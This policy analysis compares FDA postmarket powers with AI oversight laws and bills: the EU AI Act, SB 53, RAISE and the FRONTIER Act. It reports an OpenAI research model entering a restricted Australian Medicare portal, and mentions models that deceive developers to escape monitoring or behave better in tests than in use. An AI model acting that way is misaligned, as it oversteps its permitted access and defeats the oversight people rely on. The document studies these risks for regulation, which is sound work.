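Innolitics argues for shifting evidence collection from before release to after it. A study done before sale examines one version in one population, and its cost can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics proposed this approach to an FDA advisory committee in 2024, with nightly tests on artificial data designed for each hospital. It sells engineering and regulatory services to makers of medical AI, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its comparison is also incomplete, because it covers how well each method detects problems but not what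 happens after monitoring detects one.

### Earlier exchanges with devices and drugs

The FDA's guidance on weighing benefits and risks in premarket approval and De Novo decisions already allows data collected after release to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. Lenz writes that in practice the agency has been "reluctant to adopt this trade-off". That is one practitioner's experience, and it doesn't explain the reluctance. Reviewers may be too cautious, or they may know how difficult it is to remove a device once hospitals depend on it. Few AI-enabled devices take the two routes the guidance covers, so there is little experience of applying it to products like UpDoc.

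Drugs provide a much larger test. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out.

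In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported on 278 drug applications that had received accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them. Most of the unfinished trials were on schedule, so accelerated approval did not fail as badly as surveillance orders, but about a third of the 104 applications had at least one trial past its original deadline.

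Finished trials often brought disappointing results. In a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown that 20 (43%) helped patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, some based on less direct measures. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

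A drug may stay approved for years after it fails its confirmatory trial. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the agency's proposal to withdraw the drug, which kept its approval until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing that approval.

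Software suits this approach better than drugs in some ways, because its manufacturer can start collecting data on the day of release, without recruiting patients for a trial, and can correct a fault instead of withdrawing the product. But a drug stays the same while its trial runs, so even a late result applies to what patients are taking. A result that came eight years after an AI device's release would probably describe a version that nobody still used. Unlike 510(k) clearance, accelerated approval also legally obliges the company to produce the missing evidence and lets the FDA withdraw approval if that evidence is bad.

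### What respondents told the FDA

*GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action also wants manufacturers to be accountable, and supports change plans and the two-scale grid. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

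The providers' position is reasonable, because a busy doctor can't check every answer. But manufacturers can't do all the monitoring. The hospital knows which patients later turned out to have the disease, and without that information a manufacturer can track its device's answers but can't tell whether they were right. The FDA has asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

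Business groups have focused on limiting new requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs, but not as a new system of risk classes. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around those boundaries instead of the actual risk. It also opposes assuming that a function is riskier just because patients use it. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, would reserve AI-specific monitoring for unpredictable devices that pose a medium or high risk.

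The same groups had already disagreed about monitoring when the FDA asked about real-world performance in 2025. Patients called for stronger reporting after release, medical groups said manufacturers should do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices* reports that the American Hospital Association saw gaps in how the FDA monitors devices after release. Earlier, the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had enough power to regulate generative AI, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

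These positions matter because either side could get only the part of the exchange it prefers. If companies won a lighter review and defeated new monitoring duties, patients would face more uncertainty and get nothing in return.

### Licenses for AI and a separate system for academic hospitals

Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose overseeing clinical AI much as society oversees doctors. A system would pass certification exams, work under expert supervision as a medical resident does, and be reassessed for as long as it is in use. The FDA could run this process, or a new national board with the power to grant and revoke certification (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*).

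The power to decertify would directly link bad results to loss of permission to practice, which is what the FDA's exchange most lacks. AI is also easier to examine than a doctor in one respect, because testers can give it thousands of cases in a day and repeat them after every update.

The comparison with doctors has other weaknesses. A doctor who passes a difficult exam has usually also mastered simpler skills that the exam didn't test, whereas an AI system that passes may still fail at something easy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason, arguing that it implies a general, human-like ability. A bad update can also reach every hospital at once, far beyond the patients one bad doctor could harm. Finally, a license belongs to one person, whereas a manufacturer can replace the model behind a certified product overnight. A licensing board would have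 to decide which changes end a certificate, a problem the FDA already faces with modified devices.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, has a narrower proposal. He argues that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

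Such a framework could settle the status of programs like the hospital-built sepsis predictor, which don't fit well under the FDA's powers over trials and commercial products. Academic centers are also good candidates for lighter review in return for monitoring, because the same institution builds the model, sees what happens to the patients and can switch the model off without having to persuade an outside manufacturer. But the center would still be judging its own product, and a small hospital that later adopted the model might have nobody able to monitor it.

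## Duties to monitor and powers to stop AI systems outside medicine

Outside medicine, a company can usually release an AI system without a regulator's authorization. Regulators therefore can't make monitoring a condition of authorization, and lawmakers have had to write separate duties to monitor systems and powers to stop them. These laws can be compared with the FDA's powers by asking who must monitor a system, who can demand a study of it, what allows an authority to stop it, who must prove what, and what the penalties are for a breach.

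### What the EU's AI Act requires now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit. Under Article 72, the provider (the company that puts a system on the market under its own name) must follow a written plan to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. As under the EU's rules for medical devices, the provider must do this without waiting for an order, and no authority chooses the question that the monitoring should answer.

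Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that illegally rejects older applicants could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

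Almost none of this has practical effect in December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start six days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

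The postponement applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so probably no provider has an enforceable duty under either article until December 2027. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to avoid changing old systems.

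Two other parts of the Act do apply. One is its list of banned practices, which since 2 December 2026 has included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. The other is its rules for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office's full enforcement role began on 2 August 2026 and was not delayed by the Omnibus.

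### When a European system counts as changed

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must have a high-risk system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43(4).

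Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month on recruiters' decisions. The tool's technical file allows this retraining as long as the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other. A retrained version with a gap of three points needs no new assessment. If the gap reaches eight points, the change falls outside what the file allows and probably affects compliance, so the company has to have the tool assessed again.

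This works much like an FDA change plan, except that the FDA reviews a change plan before authorizing it, while most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own products. The company that sells the hiring tool would therefore choose the five-point limit itself, and an authority might not see that limit until something went wrong.

As under the FDA's rules, drift does not count as a modification, so the provider would have to find it through monitoring under Article 72. If the hiring tool's supplier replaced the underlying foundation model without notice, the change would be unplanned, but the provider would need a new assessment only if it affected compliance.

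The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a general-purpose model as the same model when its provider trains it further, so the provider's duties continue through every update. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Very few companies that adapt a large model will use nearly that much.

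### Who can stop a system in Europe

National authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, though the Omnibus gave the AI Office more of this work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it and can demand documents and, in some cases, source code. If it finds a breach, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does not do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country while other countries and the Commission consider whether to object.

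Article 82 allows an authority to act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is useful for systems that change after release, because they can meet every written requirement and still become dangerous. Until the high-risk rules start to apply, however, authorities will have few breaches to find beyond banned practices and failures to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

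The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or hire independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are "requests" under the Act, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The same ceiling applies to most breaches by providers of high-risk systems.

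### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

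Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

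New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard much like the test for a clinical hold. The final version dropped that ban. Illinois has followed with SB 315, whose main addition is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

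SB 53 and RAISE depend on developers to set their own limits and on the threat of a penalty for breaking them. Neither gives a regulator an express power to order a study or halt a model.

### Studies on demand under the FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add both powers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and impose more duties on bigger companies. The strictest duties would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

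Each of these very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to assess its handling of catastrophic risk. The assessor would report at least every six months. If new information or a material change to a model invalidated an earlier finding, the assessor would have seven days to report that.

The closest counterpart to a surveillance order is a short provision on "ad hoc" assessments. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require a very large developer to obtain one at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. Unlike the FDA, the Under Secretary would not have to wait for one of four triggers. But the assessments would cover only catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use this power to find out whether a chatbot's financial advice had become worse.

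An assessor hired by the developer has an obvious reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires Commerce to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor verified turn out to be inadequately protected. An assessor is exempt if it had identified the problem, had recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the developer's failure to make the correction was to blame. The rule gives assessors a reason to be strict, although the penalty applies only after protection has failed.

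The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed", such as a new feature or the release of its parameters, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition may not cover retraining that makes a model behave quite differently but adds no feature. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

### Eighty-four days to report a breach

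On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model did reach non-public files.

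The known damage appears to have been small, but 84 days passed between the breach and the notice. An agency that learns of an intrusion quickly can close the gap, examine its logs before it deletes them, and check whether anything else was affected. In this case, three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Emails and texts cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government caused some of the later delay.

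Existing AI laws would probably not have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. Under SB 53, the breach would not count as a loss of control because nobody was injured. The EU defines a serious incident as one that involves serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure or a violation of fundamental-rights law, and a breach involving files from a statistics portal does not clearly qualify.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, cover models that a company uses only internally, and count loss of control even if it caused no injury. But it does not define loss of control, so OpenAI might argue that an agent that oversteps its instructions is still under control as long as staff can switch it off. If the breach did count, and OpenAI had known of it from the first day and told the US government no earlier than it told Australia,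 its report would have been 81 days late. Each day late would be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so the company could have owed up to $81 million.

Two weaknesses would remain even then. First, the 72 hours begin only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. Second, the report goes to the Department of Commerce, and none of these AI laws would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia, which had the most use for the information.

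### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

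This power requires a much larger harm than an FDA order to stop distribution, but perhaps a lower probability, since a "material" risk of disaster could presumably be well below the 50% that the FDA needs. The single-incident rule matters most for products that get worse gradually. If a faulty update to a chatbot seriously injured 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the Secretary could not use this power.

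The Secretary could issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

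Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any version made by fine-tuning the model or merging it with another, and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer could not escape the order by releasing an update, just as a sponsor can't escape a clinical hold that way. However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the developer had already published the model's parameters, people not bound by the order who had downloaded them could keep using them.

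Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill would make emergency orders the only way any part of the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the bill. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* questions whether Commerce could carry it out, and the bill's text supports that criticism. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in a definition, gives that official 180 days to write several sets of rules, and authorizes no money except fees for registering developers. Emergency powers would be of little use if the department had no staff who could judge whether a model is dangerous.

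The bill would ban state rules about frontier-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed an earlier and much longer draft within hours of its release in June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

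LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will then control both houses.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill uses nearly the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act. But according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model's release or use, and show a foreseeable and imminent risk from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

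Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

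Critics also objected to the draft's rules for evaluators. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the "least bothersome" audits at the lowest price. Hashim, however, considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and AI that automates AI research.

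The argument for involving a court is serious because, under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A hostile administration could therefore shut down a company's main product for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. But a court process that begins with a detailed petition is badly suited to a risk that is by definition imminent. An order that took effect immediately and was reviewed by a judge within days would address both concerns better than either text does.

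Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft bill did not include everything it would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz replied that Cimino had addressed details and missed the bill's central problem.

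### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive went further than his company's draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The plan would let the government block risky training. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The essay also revealed that Anthropic had delayed training of its own, as reported in the title of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

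A power to block training would apply earlier than a power over release or use, at a stage when there may be no product to withdraw and no customers who depend on it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also cover development, but only once a catastrophic risk is imminent, which may be hard to prove for an unfinished model. A useful power over training would therefore need a lower threshold or a different kind of evidence, such as test results from earlier versions. Amodei calls his proposal an early outline, and its effect would depend largely on how legislators wrote that threshold.

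David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control, Axios reported in December. The charge has some merit, because large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and slowing everyone down helps the leader stay ahead. But a law can limit strict duties to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its assessors, and a block on risky training would probably affect the leading companies first. The accusation fits Anthropic's October draft better, since that draft would have protected developers from the government.

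Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Liability covers harms that the emergency powers miss, including the 60 separate injuries from a chatbot. New EU liability rules that start on 9 December 2026 also cover defects that arise from updates or continued learning under the manufacturer's control. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and damages are a weak deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company.

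Others distrust the plan for the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) welcomed the essay's warning about a commercial race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race, and he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. The same objection can be made to evaluators who work inside a company at its invitation, because the company can withdraw the invitation.

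### The regimes beside the FDA's two powers

The table covers the laws that legislatures have adopted and the main bill before Congress.

| Regime | Who must monitor | Who can demand a study | What allows a stop | Who must prove what | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA surveillance order | The manufacturer, once ordered | The FDA | Nothing; the order can't stop sales | The FDA must show that a trigger applies and identify a surveillance question | Seizure, injunction, civil penalties or prosecution |
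| FDA clinical hold | The trial's sponsor | Not part of this power | Unreasonable risk to trial subjects | The FDA must determine the risk and give its basis in writing | Injunction, civil penalties or prosecution |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The provider, for the system's lifetime | National authorities can evaluate the system and demand documents | A breach of the Act, or a risk despite compliance | The authority must establish the breach or risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches |
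| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | The provider | The AI Office can run its own evaluation | A measure the Commission considers necessary and appropriate | The Commission must justify the measure | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer, under its own plan | No express power | No express power | The state must prove a violation to collect a penalty | $1 million per violation |
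| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, under its own plan | No express power | No express power | The state must prove a violation to collect a penalty | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, plus a licensed assessor for the largest | The Department of Commerce, for the largest developers | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce must show adequate evidence, but can act first | $1 million a day; for breaking an emergency order, $10 million a day and prison |

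## Whether the medical precedent carries over to AI

The argument for giving regulators of AI powers like the FDA's rests on five premises:

1. Some serious harms appear only when people use a system.
2. The system that researchers study is still in use when the results arrive.
3. Researchers can trace harm to the system.
4. A regulator can compel the developer to cooperate and has staff who can judge the answers.
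5. Someone can stop the system in time, and stopping it ends the danger.

If all five hold for general-purpose AI, a regulator should be able to order studies of released systems and halt dangerous ones, roughly as the FDA can with devices. But the five don't always hold for devices. Surveillance orders, for instance, have seldom led to finished studies, so a fair test compares AI with devices as the FDA actually regulates them.

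### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean a different power, that of keeping a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation". The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead, for example by selling it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that this works for drugs because regulators can identify each product and its maker, know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can usually detect unapproved products.

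Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions yet, mainly because regulators would struggle to enforce testing rules and there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they think this could change. US drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, and review before sale followed in the 1930s. Similarly, regulators could first get powers to monitor and stop AI systems, and learn what to test for by using those powers.

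For *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, asked a panel of experts whether AI needs an FDA, and many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The report concludes that the FDA's approach suits finished applications, whose makers claim they do a particular job, much better than foundation models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. It also argues that AI policy concentrates on danger and neglects whether products work. The FDA weighs both, because the risks of a cancer drug are worth taking only if the drug is effective.

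The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, goes further. It recommends requiring approval for foundation models themselves, because one flawed model can affect every product that other companies build on it, and a second approval for some high-risk applications. The two institutes disagree less than it seems, because a regulator could test a general-purpose model for a few specific dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, even though nobody can certify it as safe for every use.

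Others reject approval altogether. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) accepts that concerns about AI and cybersecurity are legitimate but calls approval the wrong response, and notes that the White House later appeared to soften its position. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a model could do more harm than delaying a single treatment, because one model can help to read scans, speed up drug discovery and find software flaws.

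Delay is a serious objection to approval but a weak one to surveillance orders, because a product stays on sale while the study runs. A power to halt causes delay only when the regulator uses it, whereas an approval system delays every model, including the safe ones.

### Harms that appear only in use

Some harms appear only in use, and this is at least as true of AI as of medical devices. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that tests before release can't fully predict a model's effects, which depend on how people use it and what other tools they connect to it. For example, if many employers screen job applications with the same model, an applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them, and a test of one employer's software would not reveal this.

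Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that training may lead a model to behave better in tests than in use.

The best objection is that the worst harms from AI may come too early or be too large for regulators to learn from monitoring after release. Some arise before release. An abandoned drug sits unused and endangers hardly anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. An unreleased model can also do damage while its developer uses it internally. The OpenAI system that entered Australia's Medicare portal was a research model, so a power to study released products would not have covered it.

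A clinical hold is a closer precedent, since it applies before sale. But the FDA can impose one only to protect the subjects of a trial, and an internal AI model may have no subjects. The people at risk are outsiders who don't know the model exists. An AI version of the hold would therefore need a different test, such as unreasonable risk to the public.

The scale of possible harm is a harder problem. Under surveillance, regulators learn from injuries, which is tolerable when each injury affects one patient and a study can prevent many more. If a model had a 5% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, the chance of three years without such a disaster would be 0.95³, or about 86%. A clean record over the 36 months of an ordinary surveillance order would therefore be almost no evidence that the model was safe, and a disaster would reveal the danger too late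 to prevent those deaths. Carpenter and Ezell accept that learning step by step has this flaw, because the most severe harms may leave a situation that is hard to escape.

Regulators can still study near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants companies to disclose them along with actual incidents. A developer could count how often its agents enter systems without permission, or how often users get past the safeguards against weapons advice, long before either leads to a disaster. Near misses are useful if small failures come before large ones and have the same causes, but nobody can be sure that they do. A regulator that waits for them also accepts the risk that the first failure will be the large one, so near misses support the use of surveillance for ordinary harms but not as the main protection against catastrophe.

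### Models that disappear before the results arrive

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of an AI model at 10 to 15 months. An ordinary surveillance order can take 51 months to produce its last data, three to five times as long. By then the developer would have withdrawn the model under study and probably its successor too.

While a model is on sale, people may be using many different versions of it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator can combine data only if the products and people's experiences of them are similar enough. Thousands of patients with the same hip implant meet that condition. A bank, a school and a law firm that build on the same foundation model may not, because each adds its own instructions and data and connects the model to different tools. A regulator may therefore learn little about the risk at the school from an error at the bank.

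Developers can reply that they collect evidence much faster than device makers. In the earlier X-ray example, one hospital needed five months to collect enough cases, 253, to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and someone describes a medical emergency in one of every 10,000. The developer would have 253 such conversations in about six hours. Software could search for them, and doctors could judge within days how often the chatbot had told the person to get help.

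This reply works well when the conversation itself contains the answer, but not when the harm takes years to develop. To find out whether children who do homework with a chatbot learn to write less well, a regulator has to follow the children, however many conversations the developer stores. The children will use several models in that time, so the study can't show which one caused the harm. It could still show that the whole type of product does harm, and a regulator could use that finding to write rules for every company that sells one.

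Publishing a model's parameters helps in one respect, because anyone can then keep a copy and run the same test on it years later. If a company only rents out access to a model, researchers can no longer retest it once the company withdraws it.

### Logs and the people who never used the system

AI developers could collect far better information about their products after release than medical device makers do. They can record every question a chatbot receives and every answer it gives, along with the model version, its instructions and the tools it used. The maker of an implant usually learns nothing about it between the operation and the first complaint, and adverse event reports on devices often lack even the date.

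But logs record what a system did, and often not what happened next. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link information on which products and industries use a model, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Different organizations hold this information. The company that runs the model knows which businesses are its customers, the maker of an application sees how people use it, and a hospital, a court or the police may have evidence of harm.

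Much of the harm also falls on people who never used the system. The AI Now Institute distinguishes an AI system's users from the people it is used on, who usually have less power. For example, when an employer buys a hiring tool, an applicant who loses the job because of it may not know that software was involved, whereas a patient at least knows that a hospital treated them.

Deliberate misuse is harder still to trace. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for 500 payment reminders and sends them with false invoices. The developer's logs show 500 ordinary business letters. The victims know that they lost money but not that a chatbot wrote the letters. An investigator would need both the logs and the victims' complaints to connect the chatbot to the fraud. A study that recruited only the chatbot's users would miss the harm, because the fraud hurts other people.

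Privacy is the strongest objection to linking this information. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a government with access to the logs could do great harm. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their data, or analyzing it by methods that protect their identities. Fraudsters won't donate theirs, however. A regulator could instead send its questions to the developer and receive only totals, with independent auditors checking a sample. The regulator would learn less about individual cases, but most surveillance questions are about rates.

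Even complete records don't prove that the system caused the harm. A person who takes bad financial advice from a chatbot might have made the same mistake anyway. Here developers have another advantage over device makers, because they can randomly assign versions to existing users, while surgeons can't swap patients' hip implants to compare them. If a random half of a chatbot's users get the new version and the rest keep the old one, a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the update. To measure harm to people who don't use the system themselves, a developer would have to randomly assign versions to whole groups, such as all the applicants to one employer. The comparison also shows only whether one version is worse than the other, and both could be harmful.

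Copies of a model that people run on their own computers produce no central record. Stein and colleagues note that a cloud company hosting an openly released model can still collect data on its use. Collecting data on any scale becomes very difficult when thousands of individuals each host a copy.

### Power over developers

Drug companies have a reason to obey the FDA besides fear of fines. According to Carpenter and Ezell, they make more money from new drugs than from old ones, so they will soon need the agency's approval again and want a good reputation with it. An AI developer that can release its next model without permission doesn't have this reason. The AI Now Institute says the largest technology companies treat existing fines as a cost of doing business.

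Even the power to refuse future products doesn't guarantee that companies finish their studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31%. An AI regulator that could only impose penalties would need large ones, or a rule that a company with an overdue study may not release its next model.

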